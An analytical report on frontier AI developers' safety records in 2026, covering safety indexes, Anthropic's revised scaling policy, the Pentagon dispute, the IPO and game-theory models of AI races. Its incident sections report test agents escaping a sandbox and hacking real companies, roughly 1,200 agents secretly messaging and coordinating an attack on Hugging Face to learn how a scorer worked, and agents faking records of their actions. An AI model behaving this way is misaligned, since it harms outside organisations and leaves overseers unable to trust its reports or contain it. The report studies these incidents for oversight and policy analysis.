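The Future of Life Institute also compared what each company had published about tests of its main model in spring 2026. The top three and Meta all reported testing their models' ability to hack and to help with biological and chemical weapons, and said how dangerous they judged the results to be.

Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether Claude Opus 4.7 could help someone make a known type of biological or chemical weapon, and it applied stronger protections. OpenAI put GPT-5.5 one level below its highest danger category in both biology and hacking after tests, some of them run by American and British government institutes. Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached its early-warning threshold for hacking, but not its critical level. Meta reported that Muse Spark met its "high risk" threshold for chemical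 and biological weapons before it added safeguards, and judged that the safeguards reduced the risk to moderate or lower.

xAI published scores for Grok 4.1 on a handful of science and hacking tests, but gave the model no risk level. It published no tests of whether the model could automate AI research, the ability that matters most for recursive self-improvement. DeepSeek published no dangerous-capability tests for its V4 model, and neither did Alibaba or Mistral for theirs. Z.ai reported how well GLM-5 finds vulnerabilities in software, but it presented this as an achievement, not as part of a risk assessment.

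So the leading developers give outsiders much more to criticise, but they still mostly assess their own work. The expert panel found almost no genuinely independent review of any company's safety tests, and noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had paid some of their outside testers. When Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.7 couldn't yet automate its research, it relied partly on the judgement of its own responsible scaling officer, who had talked to staff and watched how they used the model. OpenAI said its staff had been using its model widely for some time before outside testers finished testing it.

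The later companies were slow to publish safety frameworks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed them in 2023, and Anthropic published the first that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with frameworks, including Meta and xAI but no Chinese company. All twelve had published by the end of 2025, so Meta and xAI took up to 27 months to follow Anthropic. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Mistral still had no framework in summer 2026, almost three years after Anthropic published its own.

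Anthropic's example may have helped the number of frameworks grow from one to twelve, but governments probably deserve some of the credit. They got many developers to promise frameworks at a summit in Seoul in 2024 and have since begun to require them by law. Meanwhile, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened their promises to pause if their models become too dangerous.

### Do the worst-rated developers dismiss the risks?

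xAI fell from fourth place in the previous index to seventh, and for the first time it didn't answer the survey. The experts found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. xAI has a safety framework, but nothing in it connects a dangerous test result to a decision about release, and it doesn't say who would make that decision. The experts also criticised the company over reports that Grok had produced child sexual abuse material on a large scale and that people had used it to make fake nude images, including of minors.

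Yet Elon Musk doesn't dismiss the risks. He co-founded OpenAI and personally supported SB 1047, a proposed Californian law on AI safety. The expert panel noted a gap between what Musk says and what xAI does. xAI seems to be only partly safety-minded, with a worried leader but little sign of spending on safety. This makes it harder to predict how a company will behave from what its leader says about extinction.

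DeepSeek has published no safety framework, no whistleblower policy and no tests for dangerous abilities. The experts found little sign that it had engaged with existential risks. But they didn't report its leaders denying those risks, and the company's silence is weak evidence of what its leaders believe. Chinese companies also have less reason to make voluntary commitments, because their government already imposes binding rules. These require developers to register their algorithms, pass security assessments before deployment and label AI-generated content. Fines can reach 5% of turnover.

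Those rules don't fully excuse DeepSeek, because none of the binding national rules covers the risks that safety frameworks are meant to address, such as weapons and loss of control. A Chinese policy document mentions loss of control and calls for regular testing, but it isn't binding. One of the experts described leaving existential safety entirely to the government as "complete passivity".

Other Chinese developers did somewhat better. Z.ai answered the survey, which xAI did not. The experts praised Alibaba for disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave, and for dealing properly with an AI agent that had acted without permission. xAI, an American company run by a man who fears AI, ranks below two Chinese companies that have published no framework.

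Mistral, whose leaders consistently play down the risks of frontier AI, is the clearest example of a dismissive developer in the index. It came last, as one would expect if attitudes matter. Meta, which also seemed dismissive a few years ago, has risen from sixth place to fourth. The experts noticed that it took the risks of advanced AI more seriously after a change of leadership, although they criticised it for enforcing an agreement that stops a former insider from disparaging the company. Meta's improvement shows that a dismissive developer can change, but it doesn't show whether the cause was its rivals' example, its new leaders or the approach of new laws.

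The better-rated companies don't always act in line with what their leaders say, either. The experts contrasted Demis Hassabis's public warnings with Google's reluctance to cooperate on policy. They praised Anthropic for refusing to allow domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, but criticised its "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that reportedly killed around 120 children. Amodei said he didn't know how the military had used Claude in the strike. He added that its use didn't cross Anthropic's red lines because a person had made the final decision.

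### How AI agents broke into other organisations' systems

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. It ran them as agents, with little supervision, in an environment that was supposed to be sealed off. The agents got out through a previously unknown software flaw and attacked Hugging Face, a company that stores and shares AI models and code. OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July.

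The disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. It began the review on 23 July and eventually covered 141,006 test runs, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026). By 24 July it had found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations. It notified the organisations on 27 July and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. The earliest activity dated from April, so Anthropic had missed it for about three months, and two of the organisations hadn't noticed the break-ins either.

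Anthropic's models could reach the internet without having to escape, because Irregular, an outside company that runs hacking tests for developers, had left them connected after a misunderstanding with Anthropic. Their instructions said that they had no connection. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 got into the database of a real business that had the same name as a fictional company in the exercise. In another, Claude Mythos 5 put malicious software in a public code library, and 15 real systems downloaded it within about an hour, as Business Today's *Anthropic resumes Claude testing after real world hacks* reports.

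Anthropic said it found no evidence of its models pursuing their own goals or deliberately trying to escape (Hamit, 2026, *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*). That is plausible for a model told that everything it could reach was part of a game, but it is Anthropic's assessment of its own models.

On 4 August, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had attacked a real website during a test by Irregular, again because the site shared a name with a fictional target. The next day, Meta confirmed a report by the news site The Information that its Muse Spark model had broken into another company during an Irregular test. The model also changed something in the company's internal system, according to *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026). Meta said it would publish a full account once it had all the facts.

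Three competitors with different attitudes to risk hired the same testing company and suffered from much the same mistake. Several careful developers offer less protection if they all depend on the same supplier.

Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in September, according to *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026). In October it reported that its agents had interfered with government websites during testing, according to *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* (Moon, 2026).

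Both leading companies interrupted their work. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had paused its testing while it improved the isolation of its test environments, according to CBS News' *Anthropic reveals Claude "gained unauthorized access" to "real-world systems" during testing*. Anthropic suspended its hacking tests on the day it found the first signs of a problem, and resumed the external ones after about a month. By then it had built a system that watches for escape attempts and can block them, and had moved about 150 product engineers to security work. These were real sacrifices for companies that measure their lead in weeks. But a company that had accidentally hacked outsiders during testing would have had reasons to stop, whatever its leaders thought about the risk of extinction.

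### What METR found at OpenAI

OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spend six days at its offices investigating the Hugging Face attack. They published a 91-page report on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own 37-page account, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

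METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had discovered a way to message each other. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks, so they looked for ways to cheat. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, even though they recognised that the attack was outside their task.

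The agents also organised themselves. One gave out hundreds of assignments, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. They wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had reached their answers, so they researched how to tamper with the records of their actions. About 7% of the records the investigators examined contained faked entries, all of them small trials. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

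This falls well short of the loss of control that people fear most, since the agents were mainly trying to get a passing score and the attack ended. But hundreds of AI systems cooperated for days against the intentions of their developer, one of the companies that outside experts rate highest. Most of the activity came from an unreleased model that OpenAI was using internally. Based on evidence gathered before the attack, the index's experts had complained that developers paid too little attention to the risks of such internal use.

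OpenAI decided what the investigators could study. It excluded its safeguards, the full extent of the break-in and its plans to prevent another one. Greenblatt notes that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and that the compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July, the last day the investigation covered. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the report, though METR says that nothing removed was important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

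METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. It used AI agents to read much of the material, though it says they are often unreliable. It also admits that it made some judgement calls in drafting partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. METR stands by its conclusions, and there is no particular reason to doubt them. But they concern what the agents it investigated did, and don't show whether OpenAI's safeguards were worse than its competitors'.

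### A difference in risk, or in disclosure?

By early August, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were the only major developers that had disclosed break-ins during tests. This doesn't show that xAI and DeepSeek are safer. Anthropic found three incidents in 141,006 runs, about one in 47,000, and only because it looked for them. A developer that ran fewer tests or never reviewed them would probably have found nothing, and one that found something might not have disclosed it.

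The companies with the best grades don't necessarily pose the least danger. The danger from a developer depends on how capable its models are as well as on how carefully it handles them, and the index doesn't combine the two. Suppose one company's precautions prevent nine accidents out of ten, and another company takes no precautions. If the first company's models would cause twenty times as much harm without precautions, that company is still twice as dangerous. The companies with the best safety ratings also build the most capable models, so they run the most dangerous experiments.

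Safety-minded developers differ greatly from others in disclosure and moderately in precautions, but it is uncertain how much they differ in risk. The best evidence that attitudes affect behaviour beyond disclosure is that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models cheat much less than xAI's, and that xAI has a worse record of harm to the public. Google DeepMind's poor result on cheating weakens this evidence. None of the evidence shows that a safety-minded developer can reliably contain its most capable systems.

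Disclosure can also reduce risk. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had disclosed an embarrassing failure, and then it urged other developers to do the same. This is one of the clearest examples so far of one developer's openness improving another's safety. The influence ran from OpenAI to Anthropic, the reverse of what Anthropic's theory of a race to the top would suggest.

However, it depended on what OpenAI chose to reveal. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with enough access to run the models and study their training data. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *Brief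 independent investigation of agents' behavior* went further and asked for the access and editorial independence that American plane crash investigators have. The reader suggested that legislators should consider requiring this for sufficiently severe incidents if developers won't grant it voluntarily.

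## Do safety commitments survive competition?

Developers can easily keep safety promises that require little sacrifice. In 2026, several promises began to require a lot. Anthropic dropped a promise to pause, but it also defied the Pentagon, and OpenAI held back a model it had planned to sell.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic promised that if a model reached a certain level of danger, the company would put matching safeguards in place before going further. It rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026. The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) with its replacement, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

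| | May 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic promise | Not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards keep risks "below acceptable levels" | To carry out the company's own plans, and to recommend stricter measures that it "cannot commit to following" alone |
| Pausing | "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" | Delay if Anthropic is clearly ahead, or if all close rivals have strong safeguards |
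| If rivals are careless | Anthropic may lower its safeguards, but must admit the overall risk and press the US government to regulate | No duty to delay, but Anthropic must explain its reasoning in a public report |
| AI that automates AI research | A written case that the risks are acceptable, once a model can do an entry-level researcher's job | A higher threshold, at which AI progress doubles in speed, and the written case becomes a recommendation |

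The old promise to pause training was narrower than it looks. The ASL-3 Security Standard protects models from thieves who don't work for a government, and Anthropic had activated it by May 2025. In February the company gave up the general promise, which would have covered later and much more dangerous models.

Even the general promise had an exception. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to relax its rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. In 2024 it widened the exception to cover any rival about to reach a dangerous level without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund trace this history in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for GovAI, a research organisation. They say many people thought the promise was binding and Anthropic failed to correct them.

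Anthropic's new policy requires it to delay in two situations, both involving a model that could roughly double the speed of AI progress. If there is clear evidence that no competitor is close to having such a model, Anthropic must wait until it can argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it loses its lead. If every competitor at that level can already make such an argument, Anthropic must match their precautions before continuing. Neither rule applies when several companies are close together and at least one is careless. A promise would matter most in that situation, which is also the most likely one because the leaders are only weeks apart.

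In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it can still pause whenever it sees fit, which leaves the decision to whoever is running the company at the time.

Anthropic's main defence is the replacement argument, that less careful rivals would set the pace if it stopped alone. Announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons. It had hoped that a model reaching a dangerous threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but its test results were too ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. It also said that American politics had turned against regulation and that some future safeguards may be beyond any single company. The research organisation RAND describes its strictest standard for protecting models from theft as "currently not possible".

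In other statements, Anthropic put more weight on competition from its rivals. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone", according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reports. According to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

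Chris Painter, METR's policy director, read an early draft of the new policy. He said it showed Anthropic moving its safety plans into "triage mode" because methods of measuring and reducing risk were falling behind the models, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026). If he is right, an agreement among the developers would also need to give them time to improve those methods.

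The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to deceive itself because, as Williams and Freund note, admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. On 10 February, two weeks before the revision, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't yet replace an entry-level researcher, but said that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult". The revision then removed that threshold. Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so it hadn't avoided the subject. Still, a company whose models are approaching a threshold it set years earlier will find reasons to change it, and some of those reasons may be good.

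A developer with no rivals would still face unreliable tests and unattainable security standards, but it could wait until the science improved. Anthropic thought waiting would only let someone worse take the lead. Competition was therefore probably necessary for the decision, even if it wasn't the only cause. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that blaming competitive pressure oversimplifies what happened but doesn't seem wrong.

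Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, is more cynical. She thinks Anthropic never paid enough attention to the harm its products already do and is now dropping a "veneer of safety" that it used for marketing. Her account fits the broken promise, but it doesn't explain as well why Anthropic built the filters against biological and chemical weapons that its old policy required, or why it was quarrelling with the Pentagon at about the same time.

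Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to see it more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise it wouldn't keep. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which also covers some models it uses only internally. But they think a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and might have moved governments to act. They don't expect the same effect from a report that calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies going ahead.

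Nobody found out whether Anthropic would have kept the promise. The company acknowledged in the new policy that the situation it feared, in which it stopped while careless rivals carried on, had "not yet arisen".

### Refusing the Pentagon

Within days of the revision, Anthropic refused a government demand to drop all restrictions on the American military's use of Claude, though refusing carried a much more immediate penalty. It wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might endanger military systems. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon. Altman said it also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force, but limits like these depend heavily on their exact wording.

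Anthropic went to court and got opposite rulings, because the government had issued two designations under different laws. In August a federal court in California found one to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the litigation was still going on in mid-November, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026).

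The appeals court's reasoning could discourage developers from being cautious well beyond this case. A developer that can change or restrict a model after a customer has started using it can also correct the model if it misbehaves. If government buyers treat that ability as a threat, developers have a reason to give it up.

The demand came from the Pentagon, which wanted no supplier to limit it, rather than from competition among developers. The California ruling suggests that the punishment was at least partly political. But competition made refusing riskier, because the Pentagon could turn to other companies. A sole supplier would have had more bargaining power, although the government might have tried harder to compel it.

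Anthropic could afford to keep this commitment, and did. Its revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. The refusal also won admiration from employees at rival companies, whom Anthropic would like to hire.

However, the line Anthropic defended was narrower than the one the industry used to draw. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that companies that once broadly prohibited military work now take part in it. Max Tegmark, the physicist who chairs the Future of Life Institute, pointed to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, among others. By 2026 the companies had already agreed to work with the military, and the dispute was about how far that work should go.

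### OpenAI shelves a model

On 28 September, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users authorised. In the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026), a spokesperson said OpenAI had also recently paused training of its most advanced models.

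OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November instead. It therefore went two to seven weeks longer than planned without a new flagship model. Its lead over Anthropic on Epoch AI's index that autumn was about seven weeks, so the delay was a real sacrifice. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, cheats very rarely in Gray Swan's tests, but Mowshowitz complains that it drifts beyond the task its user set. The Journal reported a very similar fault in the shelved model, so OpenAI may have reduced that fault without removing it.

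Pressure from rivals would normally have pushed OpenAI to release the model on time, so this looks like safety standards winning, though commercial motives could also explain it. Customers don't want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, especially from a company whose agents had attacked Hugging Face that summer. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares. Experts interviewed for the Los Angeles Times article thought a reputation for caution could help AI companies with investors, and with politicians before the midterm elections.

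Restraint is harder for a company when a model would please its buyers but endanger everyone else. Anthropic has faced this situation at least twice. In 2022 it held back a chatbot over safety concerns, and a few months later OpenAI released ChatGPT and got the acclaim. Futurism recounts this sceptically, as a central part of Anthropic's "mythology". In 2026 Anthropic decided against releasing its Claude Mythos model to the public because the model could easily write code that exploits flaws in other people's software, according to LeoDex's *Anthropic warns AI agents could soon improve themselves without human intervention*.

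Anthropic probably lost a good deal of business both times. The 2022 decision didn't prevent the rush that followed ChatGPT, so it gave the world a few extra months at most. It also didn't ruin Anthropic, which later caught up.

In each of these cases, a company made one decision about one model or one customer and could roughly estimate what it would lose. The promise Anthropic dropped in February was open-ended. Nobody could say how long a pause would last or how far ahead Anthropic's rivals would be when it ended.

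### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories object that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first". They accuse the company of using its safety image to court investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for regulation that suited it. They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

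At least 80 prominent people had signed by the first day, The National reports. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *AISN #86* (2026). The signatories include the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker, Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf and xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin. Nate Soares, who thinks superintelligence would kill everyone, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to develop AI as fast as possible, both signed.

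Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said that people who disagree about almost everything could all see the danger of a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good" (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*). The coalition is strikingly broad, but that doesn't make the charges more likely to be true. Soares and Verdon want opposite things from Anthropic, and each would presumably be unhappy with any policy that satisfied the other.

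The charge about self-improvement has the most support, much of it from Anthropic. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that, in its filing for the share sale, the company described a "virtuous cycle" in which each Claude model helps build the next, and which may give the company a competitive advantage. Claude reportedly accounted for more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September. Warning the public about this process while advertising it to investors invites the criticism.

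Anthropic did weaken its pledges, but it announced the February revision with a long explanation, so "quietly" is unfair to that change. The word better fits the footnote about careless rivals. The Center for AI Safety alleges that Anthropic tried to weaken bills in California and New York. An Anthropic spokesperson had said in September that the company had been calling for regulation for several years. Both could be true, since a company can support regulation in general and still try to soften a particular bill.

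The statement's organisers write that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, and they single Anthropic out because it presents itself as the safe one. The statement doesn't rank developers and, as Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) points out, it isn't a technical test of Anthropic's models. Someone could sign it and still agree with the experts who rated Anthropic the most careful of nine developers, since Anthropic's grade, the best of the nine, was a C+.

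After Anthropic's record IPO, its CEO, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems", taking as long as necessary to be confident that they were safe and would stay under human control. He added, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*).

Taken literally, this is close to the promise Anthropic dropped in February, with no exception for careless rivals. But Amodei made it in a message marking the listing, set no threshold, and named nobody outside the company to judge whether Anthropic had kept it. The 8 July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

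Hendrycks blames the company's belief in its own virtue, which is a different explanation from competition. Samuel Marks, who does safety research at Anthropic, cited both kinds of cause when his colleague Jacob Coxon resigned in September. Speaking for himself, he said that AI developers continue despite the risk because of "commercial incentives and a belief that they are in a race" with less responsible companies, TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) reports. The two causes are hard to separate, because a company's belief that it must win depends on having rivals it distrusts. They could be told apart if Anthropic gained a long and obvious lead, because a company driven only by its rivals would then slow down, as Anthropic's policy requires.

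### What shareholders change

Anthropic's share sale on 19 November was the largest on record. Investors seem not to have minded the statement. The shares closed 17% above their offer price on a day when the main American indices fell by more than 2%.

By then Anthropic had committed itself to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Of that, $69.8 billion falls due within 12 months, which would take all of Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter rate of about $68 billion a year. This gives Anthropic a strong reason to keep releasing models that customers will pay for, whatever its shareholders want.

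But the sale also makes a short delay easier to survive. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and expected about $79 billion from the sale. Together, these would cover the next year's commitments three times over. Most of the $895 billion falls due later, so a pause of a few months looks affordable, but one of several years does not.

The listing also affects the people who would decide on a delay. Co-founders must wait up to a year to sell their shares, and most other existing holders up to 180 days. Employees, however, could sell up to a tenth of their holdings immediately. For the next few months, much of these people's wealth depends on a share price that a delay could push down.

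Anthropic's voting structure is meant to keep outside investors from deciding how fast the company moves. The seven co-founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body whose trustees may not directly own Anthropic stock, elects four of the seven directors. Public shareholders can't outvote the founders or the Trust. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its board must weigh a public mission against profit. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the founders lose their control if fewer than three of them remain in their holding company for 90 days. The Trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended.

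The Trust also has some say over safety. Since April it has been able to request outside reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Normally the chief executive and the officer in charge of the scaling policy decide whether a model is safe enough, but if they rely heavily on the argument that rivals pose similar risks anyway, the board and the Trust must both approve the report.

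These arrangements protect Anthropic from shareholders who want it to hurry, but protect it much less if the founders want to hurry. Anthropic had no public shareholders when it dropped its promise to pause, and its rules already required the board to consult the Trust and approve the change.

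## What do models and experiments say about racing and safety?

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause because it expected less careful rivals to carry on without it. Whether a company in that position should slow down anyway depends partly on how its rivals would respond. Economists study such problems with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Game-theoretic models can help people work out what follows from their assumptions and which assumptions matter most. The level of danger from AI is one of those assumptions, so the models can't measure it.

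In nearly all models of AI races, developers that fully understand the danger still go faster than they would if they chose a pace together. The models differ on whether one company's restraint would slow the others, and on whether rivals should know more about each other.

### Cutting safety to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents a simple model that later work on AI races usually cites. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is also its chance of avoiding a disaster, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

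The result also depends on the teams' maximum capability and their "enmity." Capabilities vary randomly between zero and the maximum. The higher the maximum, the more the race depends on skill and the less a team gains by skimping on safety. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing, from 0, where it is equally happy for a rival to succeed, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

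Armstrong and colleagues give formulas for the equilibrium, the point at which no team could do better by changing only its own safety level. With a maximum capability of 2 and an enmity of 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

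Adding teams makes a disaster more likely because a team's recklessness can cause one only if that team wins. With five evenly matched teams, each team's shortcuts on safety put it at risk only one time in five, but they still help it overtake the others.

Surprisingly, teams take more risk in a close race when everyone's capability is public. A close runner-up could overtake the leader by taking more risk, so the leader has to take more risk too. With an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level equals its lead. A leader 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.1 and has a 90% chance of causing a disaster, while a leader a full point ahead can choose complete safety. If the teams don't know who is close to whom, they can't respond to a close race in this way. The leading AI developers are weeks apart, and independent testers publish their scores, so their race is something like the most dangerous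 version of this model.

In some cases, though, public information lowers the risk. With two teams, an enmity of 0.1 and a maximum capability of 0.5, the risk is 70% if each team knows only its own capability, but 19% if both capabilities are public. Teams that barely mind losing skimp on safety only when the race is very close, and if capabilities are public, they can see when it isn't. Extra teams can also reduce the risk slightly if capabilities are private and skill matters a lot, because the winner of a larger field is likely to be very capable, and very capable teams don't need to skimp on safety.

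Enmity matters more than either exception. With five teams, halving it cuts the 60% in the table to 20% and both 67% figures to about 45%. The founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI started those companies partly because they distrusted the existing developers. Distrust counts as enmity in this sense when a leader fears what a rival would do with a perfectly obedient AI, but not when the leader fears only that the rival will have an accident.

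### When could two rivals slow down?

The teams in Armstrong's model choose once and can't react to each other. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), Drew Fudenberg of MIT and Andrew Koh of Columbia University instead model two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at its own steady pace, which is slower than a firm's top speed. The firms face a constant risk of a disaster that would permanently end both their profits, but only while the more advanced firm is beyond what safety research can handle.

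In this model, pacing means advancing exactly as fast as safety research. A firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls as its rival's capability grows, but its own capability has the larger effect, so both firms profit when they advance together.

Suppose that safety research moves at half of full speed, and that racing together makes each firm's profit grow by 0.1, or about 10%, a year. Pacing together gives half that growth. Racing therefore adds 0.05 a year of growth, but it also adds a yearly risk of losing everything, which economists call the hazard. In the simplest version of the model, the hazard is the same however far the firms go beyond safety research. It reduces the value of future profits at the same rate that growth increases it, so both firms prefer pacing once the hazard exceeds

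(1 − 0.5) × 0.1 = 0.05,

or about a 5% chance of disaster a year.

Preferring joint pacing isn't enough to bring it about, because neither firm can choose it alone. To see why, suppose the joint growth of 0.1 consists of 0.3 from a firm's own progress minus 0.2 from its rival's. Suppose also that the hazard is 0.08 and that firms discount future profits at 20% a year. These numbers are invented, but they fit the model's assumptions. A firm's expected value, in multiples of its current yearly profit, is then:

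| | Rival always paces | Rival always races |
|---|---|---|
| Firm always paces | 6.7 | 3.0 |
| Firm always races | 12.5 | 5.6 |

If the firms had to choose their speeds once and for all, this would be a prisoner's dilemma, and both would race and get 5.6 when they could have had 6.7. A firm that slows down alone does worst, because it loses business to its rival without gaining any safety, since the hazard depends on whichever firm is ahead.

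The firms can avoid a race because each can react to the other. A firm that breaks away can't expect to get 12.5, because its rival will start racing as soon as it notices, and both will end up with about 5.6. If each firm expects this response, neither wants to break away and pacing lasts. But if each expects the other to race regardless, both race, and neither can gain by slowing down alone. Both outcomes are equilibria, and the firms' expectations determine which one occurs. At a hazard of 0.08, the racing equilibrium carries a 55% chance of disaster within ten years, even though both firms see the danger and would rather slow down.

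When the hazard is below 0.05, racing is the only equilibrium. Between 0.05 and 0.15, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Above 0.15, which is half of the 0.3 that a firm gains from its own progress, pacing is still an equilibrium but constant racing is not. A firm in the lead would then rather slow down for a while even if its rival kept racing, because the danger it avoided would outweigh the growth it gave up.

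Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If safety research moved at 80% of full speed in this example, the two limits would fall to 0.02 and 0.06, and a hazard of 0.08 would be enough to rule out constant racing. Two firms that had already got ahead of safety research would pause for it to catch up if catching up took less than about 19 months. If it took longer, they would rather keep racing, because the systems they had already built would stay dangerous during the wait.

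The firms in this model care only about profit. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that also cared about harm to others would pace more readily. That is a reason to want safety-minded leaders, but both firms have to be willing to pace, and a rival that believed the hazard was only 0.03 would see no reason to.

### Hidden progress and distrust

Developers often use their strongest models internally before releasing them, so a rival may not notice straight away that a developer has sped up. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay between building a model and revealing it. A developer can race in secret during the delay and keep its lead after the rival starts racing too.

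In the example above, pacing survives a delay of up to about 2.2 years. If the hazard is 0.055, just above the point where pacing becomes worthwhile, it survives a delay of only about four months. Firms that only slightly prefer pacing therefore need to watch each other closely. Fudenberg and Koh suggest an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with ongoing, employee-like access to a developer, who could report on models before release.

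This version of the model assumes that only released AI models are dangerous. The attack on Hugging Face came mostly from an AI model that OpenAI hadn't released, so the assumption leaves out some of the danger of racing in secret.

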